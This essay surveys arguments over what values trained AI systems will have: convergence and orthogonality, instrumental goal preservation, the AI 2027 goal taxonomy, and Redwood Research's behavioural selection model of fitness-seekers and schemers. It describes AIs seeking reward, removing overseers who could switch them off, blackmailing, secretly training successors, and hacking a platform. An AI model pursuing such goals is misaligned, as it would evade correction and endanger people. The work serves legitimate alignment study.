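### Values as rules for getting along

Matthew Barnett separately argues that care for humans isn't such a small target. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who predicts that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. They say you could fill a book with stories of how this came about, but it won't happen unless the most powerful forces in the world are trying to bring it about. They apply the same reasoning to superintelligence.

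Barnett considers three things that "human values" could mean in arguments like this. The first is what individuals want for themselves and their families. But eight billion people want different things, and nearly everybody alive a century ago has died, so there has never been a single set of such wants for an AI to fail to adopt. The second is the tastes and traditions that distinguish cultures, but it isn't clear why a change in those would be a catastrophe. The third is the rules that let people live together, such as laws against murder, theft and assault. Losing these would matter a great deal, but Barnett thinks they are quite easy to arrive at, and that even many alien civilisations might develop a rule against stealing.

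Companies want AIs to do human jobs, in an economy whose laws already treat humans as persons. Barnett expects AIs to inherit these legal concepts rather than have to discover them for themselves, much as the United States inherited legal principles from Britain. He also observes that many people find it natural to care about animals, while hardly anyone cares about making as many paperclips as possible. Concern for other beings seems to be a less arbitrary value than the ones in the usual thought experiments. Barnett claims only that respect for human rights isn't an extremely narrow target, not that AIs will necessarily have it.

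An obvious objection is that a rule against killing persons protects only those who count as persons. Laws against murder have never protected pigs, and people who commit atrocities often begin by denying that their victims are fully human. AIs could have excellent rules for dealing with one another that did not protect humans. Barnett replies that our situation would be very different from that of animals, because animals can't speak and didn't produce the culture that humans learn from.

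But the ability to speak hasn't always protected people from others who gained by ignoring them. Law works best for those who can respond to violations by fighting, voting, going to court or refusing to trade. Humans could do all of this to the first capable AIs, so those AIs would have good reason to obey the law whatever they wanted. If AIs later did almost all the work and ran the courts and the police, that reason would disappear. The AIs' upbringing inside human institutions would still protect us if they had come to value the rules for their own sake. Barnett gives reasons to think such a value is natural and easy to describe, but that leaves the earlier question of whether training would produce it.

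### Whether the pessimistic case can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's main charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is that Yudkowsky and Soares have no testable theory. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an obvious stake in the debate, but the charge deserves an answer. They point out that the book's main chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on Mink and the company that makes it, with almost no experimental results. They want a theory of training that makes predictions about current systems, and don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They write that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

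Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it was friendly, and many goals could make an AI play a nice character. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison you, but without specific evidence of a plot you should assume there isn't one.

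This is a good reply to anyone who treats the mere possibility of a hidden motive as evidence for it. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, and partly because nobody made him bring the cookies. If the company had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, his would be much weaker evidence of generosity. An AI's friendliness has been through a similar selection process.

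The pessimists have also explained why they wouldn't expect clear signs yet. Soares compares current models to squirrels, which breed successfully and have never invented birth control. That is no evidence about what squirrels would do if they became much smarter. Pope rejects all such comparisons between evolution and training, and Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he won a $50,000 prize for an essay attacking one of them. Even if Soares is right, he reconciles today's good behaviour with the pessimistic view only by conceding that this behaviour can't test it.

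If both optimists and pessimists expect chatbots to be friendly at this stage, then friendly chatbots don't favour either side, and their predictions about whether a superintelligence would stay friendly are equally untested. Friendly chatbots would favour the optimists if the pessimists should have expected models to behave worse by now. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make models with today's abilities behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that their theory was always compatible with this.

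Evidence about behaviour can also change quickly. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) says that researchers sounded optimistic about alignment until they learned that AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes it harder to dismiss unintended goals as fiction, though it is not a case of AIs wanting people dead.

Barnett and colleagues are also hopeful because developers can correct bad values as they find them. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and making changes, and the same process made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard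 to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range. Belrose agrees that sudden jumps in power would be dangerous, and thinks they account for almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

If AI advances gradually, developers will have time to correct any bad values that affect an AI's behavior at intermediate levels of capability. They will have more trouble with a value that the AI has reason to hide until it is stronger, or one that causes harm only when the AI has options that nobody could safely give it in a test. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics passed centuries of tests and still turned out to be wrong at very high energies.

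## The view that greater intelligence draws values together

The optimists and pessimists about training mostly argue over which values an AI will have at the end of it. Some philosophers think these starting values matter less than the ones the AI reaches through its own thinking. Suppose parents teach a girl that the purpose of life is to count grains of sand. As an adult, she could think this over and find something better to do. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) see no good reason why an AI far more intelligent than her couldn't do the same. If careful thought led minds of every kind to much the same good values, developers could make bad mistakes in training and still end up with a decent AI.

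### Goals that move as an agent thinks

Häggström, following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, treats each possible goal as a point in a space. An agent that revises its final goal moves to a different point, so over time its goal traces a path. The path may reach what he calls a convergence point, where further reflection no longer changes the goal.

If nearly every goal is a stopping point, an AI that wants paperclips will keep wanting them however intelligent it becomes. Häggström associates this case with the orthogonality thesis. If there is only one stopping point, an AI will end up with that goal whatever goal it starts with. If there are a few, its starting goal determines which one it reaches. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a given stopping point its basin of attraction. In this last case, developers couldn't give an AI just any lasting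 goal, but they could try to start it in a basin that leads to a good one. Häggström also mentions the possibility that an AI's goal never settles.

Nobody knows which of these cases is the real one. A believer in convergence has to show that AIs with very different goals would come to hold similar values, because they could all change their minds and still end up far apart.

### A morality that moves whoever grasps it

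If greater intelligence led every AI to the same values, the obvious candidate for those values would be an objective morality. Häggström argues that every AI would adopt it only if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

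The view depends most on the claim that moral knowledge motivates. If the true morality were the Ten Commandments and an AI wanted only to win at the game of Go, it could easily work out that killing everyone would break a commandment billions of times. Unless that knowledge itself motivated the AI, it might still care only about Go. Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant for the view that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and are also more strongly moved to do it. Hume denied this.

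In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If support for realism and internalism were unrelated, roughly 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, but these figures don't suggest that anyone should count on realism and internalism both being true.

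Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, or a stronger motivation might outweigh its moral one.

Dung argues that we would not be safe even if strong internalism were true. He considers amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that they genuinely judge anything to be wrong. They could likewise say that an AI that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips had not made a sincere moral judgment, but that would not have prevented the deaths.

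A believer in convergence could reply that this AI isn't as intelligent as we supposed, because it has failed to grasp an important truth. But as Bostrom argued, a machine could lack that kind of insight and still plan brilliantly.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

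### Knowledge and values that develop together

Another argument for convergence, which doesn't rely on moral facts, is that a mind can't become very intelligent without acquiring suitable values. Dung discusses a version by the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove the morality from a highly intelligent system without damaging its intelligence.

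Dung replies that this argument connects intelligence with moral ability, and an AI could have that ability without caring about morality. He thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

Heylighen comes close to attempting this in his August 2026 paper on the evolutionary origin of values. He starts from every organism's need to stay alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry, which may save it from poisoning. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a harmful action before it kills the animal. The animal's dislike of the bitter taste is both a value and an implicit prediction that the berry will cause illness. Later selectors let an animal reject an action before trying it, as when it imagines walking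 into a thorn bush and so avoids the thorns. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together, and that no organism has a separate module of values that could be swapped for another.

Heylighen argues that any intelligence in the real world needs this connection because of what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that an agent can't examine everything that might matter. Chess offers about 30 moves at each turn, and Heylighen takes a game to last about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and outside a game there is no limit to what could happen next. Animals cope because their values draw their attention to what is relevant before they start to reason.

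Heylighen argues that the paperclip maximiser combines incompatible traits, since a single rigid goal determines all its decisions, yet it is flexible enough to outwit the whole world. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, tree roots, meteorites and burrowing rodents as well as people. Replacing wooden parts with metal ones would stop the termites but make rust a bigger problem. A language model avoids this endless search because it has learned from human writing what matters as well as what is true. If you ask it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

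This is a good argument against a mind that calculates everything from a single goal. But the shortcuts that a mind uses instead don't have to include concern for humans. Stockfish can't check the enormous number of possible sequences in chess either, so it estimates which positions are promising, and those estimates serve only to help it win. An AI could similarly learn from practice what tends to matter for making paperclips. An agent can also be dangerous without a complete list of obstacles, as humans were when they wiped out many species that were in their way without ever having such a list.

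Evidence from living things doesn't favour convergence on shared values either. Knowledge and values also developed together in wasps, yet their values differ from ours. Heylighen himself says that natural selection tends to make organisms selfish. He thinks AI will be different because people select it for usefulness, but then its safety comes from that selection rather than from its intelligence.

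He also accepts that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, training that teaches the model to reject such actions. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail, which is a much more familiar idea than making paperclips out of people. If a model can resort to blackmail while trying to help, the values it absorbed from text don't rule out every harmful means.

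Heylighen thinks conflicts between values keep an agent adaptable, because each value restrains the others, and he doesn't expect a superintelligence to eliminate these conflicts. He also doesn't predict that all intelligent minds will come to share one set of values. If he is right, very intelligent minds would rarely be fanatics, but they could still differ greatly from one another and from us.

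Dung thinks current AI gives some reason to believe that goals and abilities are independent, because developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, even a meaningless one. For example, some game-playing systems learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a superintelligence's much wider abilities. If not, those abilities would put some limits on its goals. Heylighen gives a reason to expect such limits, but not to expect them to favour humans.

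### Why an agent might protect the goal it has

The main argument against convergence is that agents tend to protect their final goals, because they judge any new goal by their current one. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would accept, because accepting would result in more paperclips. But it would be changing its goal in response to a threat, so the example gives no reason to expect that reflection alone would change the goal.

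Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that an agent that abandons its goal makes no mistake about means. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. The critic, writing on the forum LessWrong, replies that her mistake came earlier, when she still wanted a blue wall and chose not to press the button.

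The critic seems to be right if what Marian wants is a blue wall. If she only wants to succeed at whatever she is aiming at, she loses nothing by changing her aim. Another commenter in the same discussion expressed a similar difference in symbols. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's present values, and V₁, V₂, V₃ the values it will have at those times. One sort of agent maximises

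V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

It judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. Another sort maximises

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

It judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would want to replace its values with ones that are very easy to satisfy. Southan answered that the paper covers only what instrumental rationality requires, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons. He found it plausible that developers will build AIs of the first sort, as the commenter expected, because humans and current AIs are somewhat like that.

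Both formulas assume that the agent has definite values with which to judge a change, but an agent with a vague goal may not. If an AI wants to be helpful, its present idea of helpfulness might not settle whether giving a gambler a betting tip counts. When it works out an answer, it changes its goal without going against the old one. An agent can also have conflicting goals, such as honesty and kindness, and then it has no single standard for deciding which should give way. Or it may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, in which case it will welcome good arguments for changing its values.

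The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI which did this never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. It also makes the theory compatible with any change of mind, since you can always say afterwards that the real goal allowed for it.

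So the argument for goal preservation depends on what sort of goals real AIs will have. Häggström thinks humans change their aims partly because we can't see clearly what we want. He thinks a heroin addict who robs his mother comes closer to the single-mindedness of a paperclip maximiser. But an AI trained on the writing of millions of people who disagreed seems likely to start with goals at least as muddled as ours. If so, it would probably revise some of them, and the argument for goal preservation is weaker for AIs like this than for the paperclip maximiser.

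When minds revise their values by reasoning from values they already have, the result still depends on where they started, so their values need not converge. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how American legislators with very different politics came to agree about leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains. The facts were enough because legislators on both sides already wanted to protect children from brain damage. A legislator who didn't care about children could have accepted all the evidence and voted the other way.

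### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

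Müller and Cannon ask us to imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or improve its chances by killing all humans. But they don't seem to expect it to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program would think so far outside the game and then stop there.

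Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider such thoughts, but denies that it would have to accept them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "better" means better for winning at Go, it is false that keeping a promise is better when the promise doesn't affect the result, and a superintelligence would reject the claim because it reasons well. Häggström sees no need for two notions of intelligence, since he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

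Müller and Cannon's own comparison rather supports him. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. The general takes a wider view, but she gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult already cares about the child, and it isn't clear that a player who cared only about winning would discover a reason to lose.

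However, Häggström's answer works only if "better" has no meaning beyond the agent's own goals. Müller and Cannon complain that people who argue for existential risk rarely state or defend such an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that treating practical rationality as wholly instrumental appears to threaten the rational authority of morality, so it is hardly a neutral starting point. Häggström recognises this and so goes on to discuss moral realism. The charge of ambiguity therefore depends on the Tall Order.

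The argument for risk can also avoid the charge because it doesn't require intelligence in Müller and Cannon's general sense. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it surpassed us only in some strategically important areas. Such an AI could be superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at ethics. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

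### What a shared stopping point would mean for humans

Even if all highly intelligent minds converged on the same values, those values might not favor our survival. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is the objective morality. A superintelligence acting on this view would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so the AI would kill us all and turn our atoms into hedonium.

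Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. But people could arrange this only if they still had some choice about the AI's values. If the Tall Order were entirely true, any superintelligence would end up following the objective morality, whatever its makers wanted.

Müller and Cannon say that some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best solution, and that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion, perhaps without harming anyone. In that case, they think it would be odd to call extinction a risk, and Dung adds that we probably ought not to resist. They may be right, but these values would still exclude humans. Someone who hopes for convergence because they want humanity to survive needs a further argument that the correct morality, or whatever else minds converge on, is compatible with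 human survival.

If there are several stopping points, some might let people go on living and others might not. Developers would then need to start the AI with values that lead to one of the good ones, which again raises the question of what training does. Even an AI on its way to good values could do terrible things before it reached them. If it gained the power to reshape the world while it still cared only about paperclips, people might die before its values changed.

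## The view that candidate values can be listed and weighed by how training selects them

Training is likely to produce only some of the goals an AI could have, because developers write instructions, reward some behaviour and penalise the rest. Researchers who take the fourth approach try to list those goals and ask how strongly training would favour each one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needed a list of candidate values for AI 2027, its 2025 story about how AI might develop. In one ending companies keep racing, in the other they slow down, and the writers had to say what the AIs wanted in both. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, recalls in a podcast interview that they didn't know, so they wrote out a set of hypotheses (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sorts these into six kinds and gives arguments for and against each.

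Lifland would like this approach to go further. He would start with one specific training process, ask which goals it could feasibly produce, and estimate how much each step the developers take narrows that range, such as changing the training data or catching the AI misbehaving and training it to stop. This method doesn't assume that training usually instils the intended goals, or that nearly all goals are bad for us.

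Kokotajlo's list is about a fictional AI called Agent-3, which does the work of human engineers ten times faster. Its company runs 200,000 copies, which carry out AI research more or less by themselves. Agent-3 learned from video games, maths and coding problems, computer tasks and records of earlier versions doing research, and other AIs graded nearly all of its work. About 95% of the company's research effort goes into making it better at these tasks. In a small part of the training, the graders compare its behaviour with the Spec, a document that sets out how it should act. Agent-3 understands human intentions at least as well as a person does, so if it ends up with bad goals, it's unlikely to be because it misunderstood what people wanted.

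### Goals that come from the developers

The simplest possibility is that Agent-3 has the values set out in the Spec. If the Spec requires honesty and the graders reward honest answers, Agent-3 may well become honest. But whenever a misleading answer would fool the graders and score better, training pushes Agent-3 away from the Spec.

If a powerful Agent-3 stuck to the Spec anyway, humans would have a place in its plans if the Spec gave them one. But the Spec would have gaps. Kokotajlo points out that most legal codes run to far more than a thousand pages, yet judges still disagree in good faith about what they mean, especially when the world is changing quickly.

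Agent-3 might instead follow its developers' intentions, even where they differ from the Spec. That would cover the gaps in the Spec, but Kokotajlo thinks this goal is harder to produce through training. People often know exactly what their parents or bosses want but do something else. The project also has hundreds of employees, who don't all intend the same thing. And a grader reads the Spec when scoring Agent-3's work, while the developers' intentions affect the score only indirectly.

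An AI with these goals would treat people as its developers wanted it to. Most developers presumably don't want to kill anyone, so this is one of the safer candidates, but it could still go badly for people whose interests the developers ignored. Lifland thinks that if AIs do what their controllers want, who controls them matters most.

The third possibility is that Agent-3 learns a distorted version of the Spec or of the developers' intentions. Some parts of the Spec are easier to train than others. A model can avoid ever threatening to kill users without lowering its other scores, but it will finish fewer tasks if it checks whether each one belongs to an unethical scheme and refuses those that do. Training is therefore more likely to instill the first rule than the second.

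Training can also change how an AI interprets a rule. Suppose the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off if its own company slowed down. If it stopped work and complained, the developers would probably treat that as a bug and keep training. Time spent thinking about the question would also reduce its reward. Kokotajlo expects training to favour the conclusion convenient for the company. Agent-3 would still believe that it was serving humanity, much as an engineer who thinks the army is unethical may come to see it more favourably after a defence contractor offers him a good job.

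It is hard to say whether humans would have a place in this case, because that depends on which part of the Spec survives and in what form. A commenter on Kokotajlo's related post, *What goals will AIs have* (2025), suggests that it matters a lot whether the distorted goal concerns outcomes or conduct. An AI that maximised something close to human wellbeing might get rid of us to produce more of it, while one that practised something close to honesty would be badly dysfunctional but wouldn't have the same reason to take over the world. Kokotajlo roughly agreed. If so, a Spec made up mostly of rules of conduct would be safer to get slightly wrong than one that gave the AI a grand goal, as long as the distorted rules still worked as rules.

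### Goals that come from the reward

Developers use reward to teach Agent-3 other things, but it might come to want the reward itself. The main argument, much like Cotra's about the training game, is that any other goal will sometimes lead the AI to earn less reward, and training will then push against that goal. Kokotajlo separates two versions of wanting reward. In the first, the AI wants to receive reward and would rewrite the grading program if it could. In the second, it wants to do whatever the original grading process would have rewarded, so it has no reason to rewrite the program.

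There are several reasons to doubt that training would get this far. It runs for a limited number of steps, and situations in which the Spec and the reward conflict may be too rare to matter. People learn partly through reward signals in the brain, yet few care only about those signals. Kokotajlo's closest examples are heroin addicts and egoists who put their own happiness above everything. Developers could also set traps in which plainly violating the Spec earns a high reward, and see whether the AI does it.

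A powerful AI that wanted reward would want to control whatever determines its score. People can change the score or switch the AI off, so it would have a reason to get them out of the way, though no reason to hurt them beyond that. How dangerous it would be depends on how far ahead it looks, since an AI that cares only about its score on a ten-minute task would have little time to seize power.

The fifth kind of goal is something that went along with reward during training. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. The network could still get through mazes but used that skill to pursue a goal nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. "Get the cheese" and "go to the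 top right, then get the cheese" had earned the same reward in training, so something else about the network or the training method must have favoured the second.

Agent-3 might be fond of numbers that go up, a trait left over from training on thousands of video games with a score counter. If someone added a counter to its office messaging software, it might neglect its work to find out how to raise the number. The same fondness could be dangerous in an AI able to reshape the world, because it might fill the world with counters.

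Kokotajlo includes in the same category a special case in which the means to many ends become ends in themselves. Information and resources help with almost any task, so training will keep rewarding an AI for acquiring them. At first the AI may acquire them because it has reasoned that they will help it serve users. That reasoning takes up computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves an AI that wants resources for their own sake.

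This is probably the worst candidate for humans, since an AI that wants resources as an end never has enough, and we use a lot of them. Kokotajlo asks why training would select it over the Spec, the developers' intentions or distorted versions of both, since those would also earn high reward. A partial answer is that an AI uses information and resources in nearly every task, while large parts of the Spec come up only occasionally.

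### Everything else, and mixtures

The last category covers whatever the first five leave out. Pre-training might give an AI its goals by teaching it how AIs in science fiction behave, if later training doesn't override this. An AI might reason its way to a moral outlook that nobody taught it, as some people do when they take up philosophy, or all sufficiently intelligent minds might arrive at the same morality. Almost any goal might motivate an AI to do well in training, in which case it might have whichever goal is simplest. AIs with these different values would treat people in very different ways, so we can predict very little about how people would fare from knowing only that an AI's values belong in this category.

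An AI could also have several of these goals at once. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, it trades them off in every situation, like someone who pursues a career but gives 10% of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it has one goal in some situations and another in the rest. For example, a man might consider himself an altruist but think only about his career in practice, until he sees a child drowning in a pond and ruins his suit to save her.

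Kokotajlo thinks many companies with a noble mission work in the second way. They rule out whatever plainly violates the mission, then choose the most profitable remaining option. An AI like this would probably rule out killing everyone, because that would plainly violate almost any Spec, but it might not rule out a long series of small steps, each easy to justify, that left people with no power. Kokotajlo also warns that goals may be stable only within a normal range of circumstances. Two friends with the same values can disagree completely about a strange thought experiment in a philosophy class, and a superintelligence would face many situations at least as strange.

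### What the forecasters expected

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen each estimated how likely a given kind of goal was to feature prominently in an account of what drives Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds could do so at once, so each person's estimates don't have to add up to 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
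| Intended by the developers | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or means that became ends | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The three worked closely together, but their estimates for reward still differed by a factor of ten. Larsen's 90% for "other" is also awkward for the method, since it means he was nearly sure something outside the five main candidates would matter. But all three thought a mixture was likely, and none thought it probable that the AI would adopt the Spec or the developers' intentions without distortion.

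The story had to be more definite, so in it Agent-3 has a heavily distorted Spec, and its successor, Agent-4, has proxies and means that became ends. Lifland says the writers imagined an AI with a tangle of competing drives that becomes capable enough to think philosophically about how to reconcile them, and settles on goals such as power and knowledge. He recalls giving that exact outcome "maybe 10% or 20%". The table's figure is higher, at 50% to 80%, because it covers a much wider category and doesn't require such goals to prevail over the others.

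Agent-4 then secretly trains the next AI, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The list doesn't cover this case. If AIs take over training their successors, the values of the most powerful systems could depend on an earlier AI's goals, and human training would matter only through its effect on that earlier AI.

Developers could also change the outcome by correcting the problems they notice. Another commenter on *What goals will AIs have* argues that cheating for reward is often easy to spot and that companies have commercial reasons to eliminate it. A growing desire for resources would be harder to see, and companies would have less reason to look for it. Correction might therefore remove reward-seeking but leave more dangerous values in place.

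Lifland acknowledges that the forecast settles little. He says the team made the AIs in its forecast misaligned mostly because that was already the team's median view, and that he feels confused about how likely things are to go well. The list is valuable because it makes people say what in training would produce the goal they predict. For example, a person who expects an AI to love symmetry has to explain how training would lead to that. But the list includes no rule for turning those explanations into probabilities.

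### How reinforcement shifts the odds

In late 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model, which its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) summarises. In this model, motivations compete, and each gains influence over an AI to the extent that training reinforces the behaviour it causes.

Suppose three motivations compete to control a new model's actions. A desire to help the user controls 80% of them, a desire to flatter the user 15%, and a desire for the highest possible score 5%. Helping earns a reward 90% of the time, because the graders sometimes mark a good answer as bad. Flattery earns a reward only 60% of the time, because it doesn't help a user whose program won't run. Score-seeking earns a reward 99% of the time, because it leads the model to exploit the graders' mistakes as well as do good work.

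After each round of training, multiply every share by its rate of reward, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

new share = (old share × rate of reward) ÷ (sum of old share × rate of reward for all three)

In the first round, helping gets 80 × 0.90 = 72, flattery gets 15 × 0.60 = 9, and score-seeking gets 5 × 0.99 = 4.95. These add up to 85.95, so helping now has 72 ÷ 85.95, or about 84%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

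| Rounds of training | Helping | Flattery | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 70.4% | under 0.1% | 29.6% |
| 50 | 12.0% | under 0.1% | 88.0% |

At first, training makes the model more helpful, because it is getting rid of the flattery. A developer who looked at it after ten rounds would be pleased. But score-seeking earns reward 1.1 times as often as helping, and this small advantage compounds. After n rounds, the odds between any two motivations A and B are

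(odds of A to B at the start) × (A's rate of reward ÷ B's rate of reward)ⁿ

If two motivations earn reward equally often, the fraction in the second bracket is 1, and it stays 1 when raised to any power, so the odds between them don't change. Suppose that the 5% of score-seeking was really two motivations that produced the same behaviour. One, with 4%, is a desire for the score itself. The other, with 1%, is a desire for power after training, with a high score as the way to get it. After 50 rounds they have 70.4% and 17.6%. Both shares are more than 17 times larger, but the odds between them are still 4 to 1, and further training on the same tasks would not change that.

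This also works in people's favour. If the graders stopped making mistakes, helping would earn a reward 99% of the time, as score-seeking does, and would keep its 16 to 1 lead however long training lasted. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting as one technique that can help good motivations earn nearly as much reward as any other. With this technique, developers tell the model during training that some trick is allowed, so using it isn't disobedient.

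Real training adjusts the weights of a single network, which doesn't divide neatly into shares of motivation, and nobody knows what the starting shares would be. Motivations can also change, rather than just gain or lose influence. Kokotajlo describes several ways an agent can respond when following its principles lowers its reward. It may drop them, reinterpret them, avoid thinking about situations where they apply, or change its beliefs so that the conflict seems to disappear. It may also keep them, if gradient descent can't easily get from its current weights to better-scoring ones.

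### Motivations that earn the same reward

Redwood Research names three families of motivation that could all do about as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want the AI's present tendencies to keep influencing its behaviour once people are using it, or want something that leads almost directly to this, such as reward. Schemers want something further off, and seek that influence as a means to it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. A kludge might include real helpfulness, a liking for tidy code and a habit of checking what the grader rewards.

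Since all three behave about equally well in training, other factors must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research calls these implicit priors, and simplicity may be one. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training may strengthen that goal in more situations than it strengthens any part of a kludge. But the schemer also has to keep reasoning that it should seek reward only while this serves its real aim. If training never exercises the part of that reasoning that would lead it to stop seeking reward, that part may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

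This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much computation the extra reasoning takes, and nobody has measured that. A capable AI might constantly plan for distant goals anyway, and scheming would then need very little additional machinery.

The fitness-seekers are a varied group too. The standard kind wants reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Others may care only about what reinforces a single action. In basic reinforcement learning that quantity is called the return, and for an action at time t it is

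Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one moment and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the AI gets one reward at the end of the episode and γ is 1, every action has the same return as the whole episode has reward. An AI that cares about return on each action and one that cares about reward on the episode will then behave identically, and training can't favour either.

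The first two kinds of fitness-seeker might behave very differently later. Redwood Research thinks that taking over the world with a single action would be close to impossible, so an AI that cares about one action at a time could be safer, although it might still collude across separate actions. An AI that treated its whole working life as one long episode would have far more time to take over. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to keep its influence and will give up reward to do so. Developers could create this kind by accident if they notice an AI grabbing reward and train against it, because that training may select for longer-term motivations.

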